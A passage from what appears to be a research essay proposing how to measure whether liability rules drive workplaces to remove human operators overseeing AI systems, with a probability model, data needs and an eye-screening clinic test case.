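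They would also need the accident rate with and without the operator, and some measure of what the operator catches, which may not be much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from trusting the software too much. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which address the same problem, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't overturn its output.

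Data on the deployer's share of losses would be the hardest to collect. Researchers would need contracts, insurance terms and settlements, most of which are confidential. They would also need the developer's and suppliers' shares. Even complete records of payments may not show who was at fault. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* argues that liability works well only if the medical record can distinguish the software's mistakes from the natural course of the disease and the patient's failure to follow advice.

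The other columns would cover wages, union strength, the operator's other work, the cost of changing the equipment, any veto, and customers' attitudes. ALPA, the pilots' union, reports that 81% of people surveyed wouldn't be comfortable on a plane with no pilot, and an airline might keep pilots for that reason alone.

With these data, researchers could estimate the chance that a workplace removes its operator in a given year, if it hasn't done so already:

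P(removal) = F(a·C − b·D + c·w + other factors)

Here *C* is how much safer the machine is alone than with the operator, *D* is how much the deployer's share of losses would rise if the operator were removed, and *w* is the operator's cost. *F* turns the total into a probability. If the weak claim is true, *b* is greater than zero. To test the strong claim, researchers would fit one version using only *C* and another using only *D*, then compare how well each predicts removal at workplaces left out of the fitting.

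This would take a lot of data. Miller and Tucker had more than 42,000 yearly observations of hospitals and could only just detect an effect of one-third. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as much information, mostly from additional law changes, because all hospitals in a state experience the same change. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, also call for newer methods when laws change at different times. Older methods can compare states that changed later with states that changed early, which gives misleading results if the effects differ.

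American eye screening would be a practical place to start, because clinics in every state can use the same software without a specialist under the same FDA permission, while malpractice law varies between states. Insurance claims show when a clinic first billed for a screening. If the makers disclosed which clinics use their products and the terms of their indemnities, researchers could check whether clinics adopted the software sooner when the maker agreed to indemnify them, and whether this effect was larger in states where doctors faced a greater risk from lawsuits.
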